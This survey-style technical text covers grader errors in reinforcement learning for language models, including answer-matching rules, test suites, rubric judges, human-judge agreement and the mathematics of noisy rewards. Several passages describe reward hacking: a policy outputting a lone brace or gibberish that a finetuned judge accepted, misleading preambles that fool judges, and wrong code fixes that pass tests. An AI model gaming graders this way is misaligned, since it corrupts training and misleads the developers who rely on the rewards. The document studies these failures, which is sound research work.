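A checker's false-positive rate can be higher than its precision suggests. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are right, and the checker has a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99. It then accepts 744 right answers and about 8 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of about 4%. The false-negative rate is still higher, at 7%, and the gap is much larger on general science.

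Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. In one of their examples, the reference was the binomial coefficient for choosing 4 things from n. The model wrote the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the checker rejected it. In another, the reference angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°.

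Xu, Li and colleagues found many more such cases in *TinyV* (2025). They sampled four responses to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 maths problems, and looked at the 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected despite a properly boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as 38% of all responses. The sample had about a million responses, so the checker wrongly rejected around 9% of them.

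Correct answers were rejected most often because the answer or the reference used ordinary language, such as "odd" where the reference said "any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation were the next most common cause, for example "k < −5" against the interval from minus infinity to −5. In some cases, whether the rejection was an error depends on how much precision the designers wanted. For example, Xu and colleagues' taxonomy counts 85.71 as correct when the reference is 600/7, and 1.3% as correct when it is 1.27%.

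### What a refusal does to training

If the checker rejects a right answer but accepts others in the group, the policy can learn to avoid the notation that was rejected. If the rejected answer is the only right one in the group, the policy learns nothing from a problem it has just solved. When Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on hard questions, the checker found no right answer for about 50% of the prompts early in training. Rechecking the rollouts with language models put the figure at 35%. By that count, the checker discarded the training signal from about 15% of the prompts, and these were hard problems the policy had only just begun to solve.

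### Asking a model when the rule says no

Rules are usually right when they accept an answer but often wrong when they reject one, so it makes sense to have a language model recheck the rejections. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both built hybrid checkers that do this. A hybrid accepts every answer that either the rule or the model accepts, so its recall is at least as high as the rule's alone, but it adds the model's false positives to the rule's.

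TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues finetuned to recognize right answers that the rule had rejected. Using it lengthened training by 6% and raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of that gain came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, a set of questions with hard-to-check answers assembled for the same paper. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10 points there, but its average on the other three benchmarks only rose from 49.5% to 49.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6 points on those three. The training questions also came from a pool where the rule was known to fail, which favours TinyV. However, the rule-based checker graded the three standard benchmarks, so it may have rejected some right answers from the TinyV-trained models, whose training put less pressure on them to use the notation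 it accepts.

Huang and colleagues compared a wider range of model checkers. Most were generative, meaning they write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper calls the xVerify models discriminative because they output the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues first tested the checkers on the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, which are the ones they would check in a hybrid.

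They also tried to fool the checkers with 13 kinds of nonsense answers to 471 problems. One kind was a lone symbol, such as an opening brace, and another was a misleading preamble that declares the answer correct. The table gives each checker's precision and recall, averaged over the four maths datasets, and the share of nonsense answers it accepted.

| Checker | Verdict | Precision | Recall | Lone symbol accepted | Misleading preamble accepted |
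|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | After reasoning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model, finetuned by Huang and colleagues | After reasoning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | After reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Direct | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | Direct | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Finetuning made the small DeepSeek model more accurate at grading real answers but easier to fool with these two tricks. A developer who looked only at precision and recall would have chosen the finetuned version.

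Larger models were generally harder to fool, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 1% of the nonsense answers on average, while the maths-specialized version of the same size accepted 12%.

### The same checkers inside training

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using Math-Verify alone or a hybrid of Math-Verify and one of the models. The first two columns of results are averages over six maths benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. All figures are percentages from the best checkpoint of each run.

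| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the original 1.5B model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the finetuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The hybrid with the original 1.5B model scored 2.3 points higher than the rule alone and took 25.7% more training time. Longer rule-only training did not close the gap. The gain from general-verifier was larger on general science, where rules reject the most correct answers, although the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about seven of its 198 questions.

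The finetuned checker failed on all three datasets. On DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the reward from GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as a stand-in for the intended reward, fell. The policy had started answering with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. Math-Verify rejects such answers, but the hybrid then passes them to the finetuned checker, which accepted them. The table's 55.6 makes this run look much better than it was because it comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse. On general science, the two rewards diverged after only about 200 steps.

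The original 1.5B model accepted a lone symbol nearly as often as the finetuned one, so it is a little puzzling that it did not cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the checker that did best on DeepScaleR might fail with a better policy or a longer run.

Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B as the second stage. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the rule alone and 20.4% for the best generative hybrid. They conclude that developers should prefer discriminative checkers, because a misleading answer has less opportunity to sway a checker that writes no reasoning. They may well be right, but xVerify was also trained on different data from the other checkers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect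 of the output format. One successful run also doesn't establish that a policy can never hack xVerify.

xVerify is also a good example of how little accuracy on fixed data can matter in training. On Chen and colleagues' test set, Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 65.9% of the responses and the smallest xVerify model on 96.9%. Much of that difference comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify was not built for. On maths alone, the scores were 86.7% and 94.6%. Yet when xVerify replaced Math-Verify as the reward, the trained policy improved by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also mention that policies learn to add a box to their answers to get past Math-Verify. This adaptation probably explains part of the small gain, because a policy that has learned the checker's format no longer triggers many of the mistakes that a better checker would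 fix.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

For code, the weak point is usually test coverage. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, an attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. These two figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a gap in the tests, so an ordinary policy would get false credit less often.

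In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such holes affect training. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same problems. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the MBPP+ tests. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds, and everything else was the same. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

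The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. When both versions were graded with the extra tests on 292 held-out problems, the models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a harmless effect. Both versions improved on the starting model by about the same amount. So the weak tests inflated the reward substantially but did little measurable harm to what the models learned.

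Zhang then examined all 2,821 rollouts that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were clearly wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 60%. In most of the remaining cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, or required a convention that it did not state. Some programs also ran out of time. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the rules for classifying failures. A larger test suite therefore introduces new errors, and counting all 2,821 rollouts as wrong would have roughly doubled the estimated number of wrong programs.

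Training rewards wrong programs that pass the tests, yet the policy doesn't produce more of them. This is partly because a wrong program that passes gets exactly the same advantage as a right one in its group, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive according to the extra tests, and those programs received all of the positive advantage.

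Even so, the share of false positives did not grow over the 400 steps. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the wrong programs showed no sign of a common trick that training could reinforce. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, and each looked like an honest attempt with a bug.

Two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, produced false positives in similar places, and a similar share were real bugs. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also showed no growth in false positives, though the Llama runs could easily have missed a modest increase. All these results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing very short programs. A stronger policy working on a large codebase has more ways to pass a test without doing the task, and it may find one that works repeatedly.

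The false positives were also concentrated in particular problems, and Zhang could predict which ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. On the problems where some programs passed only the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of all false positives.

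An audit like this needs a second, better check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during ordinary training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. This makes sense, because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the training signal.

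### Why some checks refuse and others accept

An answer-matching rule gives 0 to a correct answer written in a form the rule's author didn't anticipate, whereas a test suite gives 1 to code with a bug that the tests don't cover. Adding more rules or tests makes these errors rarer, but rules still tend to reject correct answers and test suites still tend to pass faulty code.

Formal proofs can fail in the same way as tests. The proof checker Lean verifies every step of a proof, but not whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If the statement is accidentally trivial, a valid proof of it earns credit without solving that problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. Some make a problem too easy, and others make it impossible.

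Model checkers have no fixed list of acceptable forms, and they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But this depends on the model. In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

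The direction of the errors can also depend on the author of the check. Some test suites for coding tasks were weak and accepted wrong programs. When language models wrote new tests to repair them, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Developers therefore can't predict a reward's errors just from knowing that it comes from a test suite or a rule. They have to run the check on known right and known wrong answers, preferably ones that their own policy wrote.

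## Grading open-ended answers with a rubric

Right and wrong answers are harder to establish when a question has many acceptable ones. Two doctors can give equally good advice with different wording and emphasis, so a grader that compared every response with one reference would reject many good responses. Developers can instead list in a rubric what a good response should contain and have a judge check for it.

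The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use lists of criteria to mark students' work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics for language models by level of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives separate scores for qualities such as clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Most of the evidence on reliability concerns yes-or-no criteria, because researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with an expert's one by one.

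### From verdicts to a reward

One medical question that Gunjal and colleagues used is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

The table shows four of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened. The verdicts are for an invented response that calculates 780 mEq and recommends 150 mEq, but gives no reason for the lower dose.

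| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid complications | 4 | No | 0 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too quickly | −1 | Yes | −1 |

The response gets 9 of 14 possible points, a reward of 0.64. In general, if criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the verdict $c_j$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reward for a rubric with $k$ criteria is

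$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If some weights are negative, the denominator should include only the positive ones. Otherwise a perfect response to the bicarbonate question would score 14/13. With a single exact criterion, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

The rollouts in a GRPO group all answer the same prompt and share a denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. This means only the relative sizes of the weights affect the update. Suppose a second response applies the formula, explains the partial correction and warns about the risks, but recommends a dose that is far too high. It gets 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 points as well, so training would favour neither response.

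Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights in training by rewording the pitfalls so that avoiding a mistake earns credit. They also used one weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With these weights, the response with the dangerous dose gets 2.6 of 3.6 points and the safe one gets only 2.0. Their instructions for writing rubrics call a response invalid if it lacks an essential fact, but under a weighted sum such a response can still earn points on other criteria.

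### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues call this calculation explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge weighs the criteria itself, so it can give a low rating to a response with one dangerous mistake.

"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on about 20,000 questions, either medical or scientific. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. For comparison, the paper also trained copies of the model using as the reward a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, a rating against a reference answer, or the same four generic criteria for every question.

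Implicit aggregation worked best. Compared with the plain 1-to-10 rating, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. It also produces a 1-to-10 rating, so its advantage comes from showing the judge the criteria rather than from adding up separate verdicts. Generic criteria did worse than question-specific ones, and rating against a reference answer came close to implicit aggregation.

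GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench test, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

A second experiment shows how much the reference answers contribute. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

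| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points. The score was still 8.1 points higher than with the plain rating, but only 0.3 points higher than when the judge was simply given the reference, a baseline that Gunjal and colleagues write even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses. Using a better model to write the rubrics recovers part of the loss. Without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2% and rubrics by o3-mini to 32.4%.

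The weights seem to matter less than the bicarbonate example suggests, at least with implicit aggregation. In another comparison, the score was 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the category labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because it takes experience to anticipate common mistakes.

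The choice of judge makes a larger difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, and varied only the judge between runs. With five different judges, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. On the half of GPQA-Diamond used for testing, they scored between 0.345 and 0.406, a difference of about six questions out of 99.

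GPT-4o-mini again graded HealthBench, but on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored 0.296, lower than the 0.317 scored by the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. Training with the same judge that grades the test therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, which makes the weakness in Gunjal and colleagues' result a little less worrying.

### How often judges and people agree

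If the same rubric gives different results with different judges, at least some of the judges must be misapplying it. Researchers usually measure this by having people grade the same criteria and counting how often the verdicts match. The raw percentage can mislead, because two graders who say yes most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

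Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

The judge in *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, agreed with human annotators on 86% of the criteria. The agents met 67% of the criteria. Two graders who each said yes at random 67% of the time would agree on 0.67² + 0.33², or 56%, of the criteria, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.7.

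The judge was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times, but the error rates are quite different because the agents failed far fewer criteria than they met. The figures imply that, of about 1,060 criteria in total, the judge gave credit for roughly 23% of those the agents failed (false positives) and denied it for roughly 10% of those they met (false negatives), despite an overall agreement of 86%.

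Two other comparisons also measured agreement between people. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the flaws that project maintainers found in proposed software designs. Two human reviewers and three judge models checked the agents' answers, with each model giving three verdicts. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, and three judge models graded AI-written financial reports.

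| | *SLR-Eval* | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria graded | 852 | 4,052 |
| Two people agree | 89.6% (kappa 0.75) | 81.1% (kappa 0.62) |
| One judge agrees with one person | 89.9% (kappa 0.74) | 84.8% (kappa 0.69) |
| Judges' majority agrees with people | 92.4% and 89.7% with the two reviewers | 90.4% with the analysts' majority |

Luan and colleagues' most impressive figure, 98.7%, covers only the verdicts on which all three analysts agreed among themselves, as did all three judges. These verdicts are 71% of the total and presumably the easiest.

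A judge can agree with an analyst more often than another analyst does. Suppose every criterion has a right verdict and two analysts each find it 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with analysts as often as they agree with each other may therefore be far from perfect.

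Small disagreements also add up. Luan and colleagues applied 14,450 criteria to ten reports each. The three judges were unanimous on 85% of the individual verdicts, but they agreed on all ten reports for only 25.5% of the criteria.

These studies graded finished systems, whereas *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 664 verdicts from a training run. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human labels on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). Two of the paper's authors supplied the labels, so the check wasn't fully independent.

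Total scores tend to be more reliable than verdicts on individual criteria because some of the errors cancel. In *iRULER* (2026), a judge's total scores for essays agreed closely with those of two experienced teachers, at 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. Agreement on individual criteria was only 0.53 to 0.73.

Results in medicine vary more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the agreement rates in 13 of them, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Kappa values from ten studies ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement was usually higher on well-defined tasks. For example, judges agreed with experts on 89% of factual statements in hospital summaries, but on only 73% of judgments about mental-health counselling.

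The result also depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is an easy standard to meet, because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches one of them.

Sometimes a criterion should not count for a particular response, so neither yes nor no is the right grade. *RAR^2* (2026), which develops a more cautious version of rubric rewards, let two experts mark such criteria as not counting, and they did so for about 13% to 15% of the items. A judge limited to yes or no would still add or withhold points for these criteria.

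### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge can agree with itself, with other judges or with people, and one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. Self-agreement is the easiest to achieve. Luan and colleagues ran the same grading prompt three times and got the same verdict each time for 91% of the criteria. But a judge that misreads a criterion can give the same wrong verdict every time.

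Agreement between judges looks like better evidence, especially if they come from different companies. But language models learn from similar data and may share the same misunderstandings. In *SLR-Eval*, pairs of judge verdicts matched 94.1% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a judge and a person. (Some of those pairs came from the same model, which raises the first figure.)

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making model judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with human ratings. They split each rubric into small clauses and had five models from three companies apply them as judges. An editor model then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The editor saw no human ratings, and Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

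On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an uncertainty range of −0.037 to 0.021. An ambiguous clause probably divides the judges until the editor picks one meaning. Without human ratings, the editor can't know which meaning the experts intended.

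The experiment does not rule out a small improvement or a small decline in agreement with people. Rewriting the criteria did not clearly change either kind of agreement on a set of dialogues or on HealthBench. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its test cases.

While preparing the experiment, Han and Kim found that different judges can make the same mistake when a criterion is worded negatively. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Two judges from different companies marked it as met for a response that contained only questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed the criterion but then output the opposite verdict. Pitfalls that begin with "does not mention", like the one in the bicarbonate rubric, can cause the same confusion.

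### Checkable criteria narrow the gap

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured all the relevant kinds of agreement on the same answers. Three people and five judge models used three rubrics to grade 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The task quality rubric covered constraints that a grader can verify. The other two covered whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained made-up claims. The table gives the average correlation between two graders' scores.

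| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up claims | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the two more subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% to 66% as well as two people. On task quality, they agreed 88% as well. The answers and graders were the same, so the difference must come from the rubrics. But task quality was the only checkable rubric, so something else about it could also have helped.

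The comparison is fair because every figure compares two individual graders. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the judges with the average of three people, the correlation for task quality would have risen from 0.418 to 0.519, and judges would have appeared to agree with people better than people agree with each other. An average is easier to match because averaging partly cancels the graders' individual quirks. Reports that a judge has reached "human-level agreement" are sometimes based on this kind of mismatched comparison.

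Adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average of many judges moved towards what the judges had in common rather than towards the human scores. Liu and colleagues saw little benefit from plain averaging in training. Using the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores as the reward led to a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores from training with each judge alone.

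Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning that a grade may be unreliable. In Luan and colleagues' data, the analysts disagreed on 60% of the verdicts where the judges disagreed, but on only 17% of those where the judges were unanimous. When two judges differed strongly about a rollout, Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in the group, which gave it an advantage of zero. Filtering about 5% of rollouts this way raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. Their best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the improvement over the best single judge was only 0.006, or about half a question.

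### When experts disagree

All of these comparisons treat human verdicts as the standard, but people often disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion, nearly always by two physicians.

Most of the variation in verdicts (81.8%) came from the particular combination of physician, criterion and response. Some of this may be plain inconsistency, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4%.

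Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer prompts could therefore reduce disagreement, although the differences between these three categories account for only about 3% of its variation.

HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the judge's imperfect score mainly to the physicians' disagreement, but a judge at the physicians' level could still be making avoidable mistakes. Two physicians give the same verdict 77.5% of the time. When they disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the best possible judge would match an individual physician only about 77.5% + 22.5%/2 = 89% of the time.

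In contested cases, it is unclear what counts as a grading error. If three of five experts would give credit for a criterion worth 5 points, the intended reward could be 5, following the majority, or 3, in proportion to the votes. The designers have to choose between these, because making the judges more accurate doesn't determine which reward is intended.

If they don't choose, the choice is effectively left to the judge. Physicians disagreed most, on 30% of cases, over criteria about asking the user for more context. A judge whose grades consistently match those of the physicians who want more questions will reward asking them, and the policy will learn to ask more often, even though the judge has no errors when measured against those physicians.

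Designers can also keep only the criteria with unanimous verdicts, as Luan and colleagues did. This makes the reward more reproducible, but it probably removes a larger share of the criteria that require interpretation, since repeated verdicts in their study changed more often for criteria about insight than for criteria about following instructions. A policy trained on the remaining criteria would get less feedback on the qualities that answer keys and tests already don't measure.

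## When grading errors are random: does noise only slow learning?

Checkers reject some correct answers, test suites pass some wrong programs, and judges misapply some criteria. These errors may not matter much, because thousands of updates could average them out as long as good responses earn more reward on average than bad ones. Rad and colleagues make this argument mathematically and conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its "fate", meaning the accuracy the policy eventually reaches.

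Their argument covers rewards of 0 or 1. Rubric scores with many levels bring further complications.

### How much signal survives

A grader's true-positive rate, $T$, is the share of right responses that get credit, and its false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of wrong responses that get credit. Youden's J is the difference, $J = T - F$. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a grader that credits wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J.

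Suppose a share $c$ of the policy's responses to a prompt is right. Right responses earn $T$ on average and wrong ones earn $F$, so the average reward in a large group is

$$q = cT + (1-c)F = F + cJ$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sigma$. The average advantage is then $(T-q)/\sigma$ for a right response and $(F-q)/\sigma$ for a wrong one, and $q$ cancels from the difference between them:

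$$\frac{T-q}{\sigma} - \frac{F-q}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If half the responses are right, a perfect grader has $q = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, which gives a gap of 2.0. A grader that credits 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6, an average reward of 0.6 and a $\sigma$ of 0.49, so the gap is 1.22, which is 39% smaller than with the perfect grader.

Noise removes more of the gap in advantage between right and wrong responses on hard prompts. When only 5% of responses are right, the gap is 4.59 with a perfect grader and 1.28 with the noisy one, a loss of 72%. A perfect grader gives a rare right answer a very large advantage, but the noisy grader produces more false positives than there are right answers, which shrinks that advantage.

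Rad and colleagues then follow the share of wrong responses, $p = 1 - c$, through training. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of right response and one kind of wrong response, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, the wrong responses die out and accuracy climbs to 100%. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, the policy unlearns what it knew and accuracy falls to zero.

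### The argument and its premises

The model makes a remarkable prediction. A grader with a J of 0.01 should eventually produce the same policy as a perfect one. This depends on four premises:

- The errors are random, so they depend only on whether the response is right.
- J is positive.
- Training goes on for long enough.
- No KL penalty holds the policy close to its starting point.

The model also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights for all of them.

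Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They flipped test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. The untrained policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
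| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction at a J of zero, as the model predicts. The collapse at −0.1 is larger than the model suggests, though, since such a weak negative signal should act slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect the length limit is the reason, because overlong responses automatically earned 0, which adds false negatives and lowers the effective J further.

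The experiment gives less evidence about how well the policies eventually perform. After 1,410 updates, those trained with noisy graders were still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

### False positives or false negatives

Two graders in the table have a J of 0.3, but the one that made only false positives trained a worse policy. If 13 of 100 responses are correct, which is roughly the starting accuracy, a grader whose only mistake is to reject 70% of the correct responses credits about 4. A grader that credits every correct response and 70% of the wrong ones credits 74, of which 61 are wrong. The average reward is therefore about 0.04 with the first grader and 0.74 with the second. Because the second average is closer to 0.5, $\sigma$ is larger, and the formula gives an advantage gap of 0.68, compared with 1.55 for the first grader.

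On easy prompts, false negatives do more harm. If 87 of the 100 responses are right, the two gaps swap, and if 50 are right, they are equal. Random false positives therefore do more harm than random false negatives only while the policy gets most answers wrong. If the policy can learn to trigger the errors, false positives are dangerous for a different reason. Rad and colleagues say that their model's long-run convergence rates support the experimental result, but those rates describe a policy that is already nearly perfect, and they imply that false negatives do more harm there.

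*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite ordering. In its experiments, which trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. The formula predicts this ordering if the policies solved most of the problems for much of training.

### How long is long enough?

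Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps, but their full equation predicts a larger slowdown when the target accuracy is high. With the grader that credits 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and going from 50% to 99% takes about three times as many.

False negatives slow the last few points of improvement. When nearly every response is right, a perfect grader gives nearly everything a 1, so $\sigma$ is tiny and the rare wrong response gets a large negative advantage. A grader that rejects some right responses keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking. In the long run, the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. Cutting it tenfold takes ten times as much training, compared with about three times with a perfect grader.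 A developer with a fixed budget would therefore end up with a worse model.

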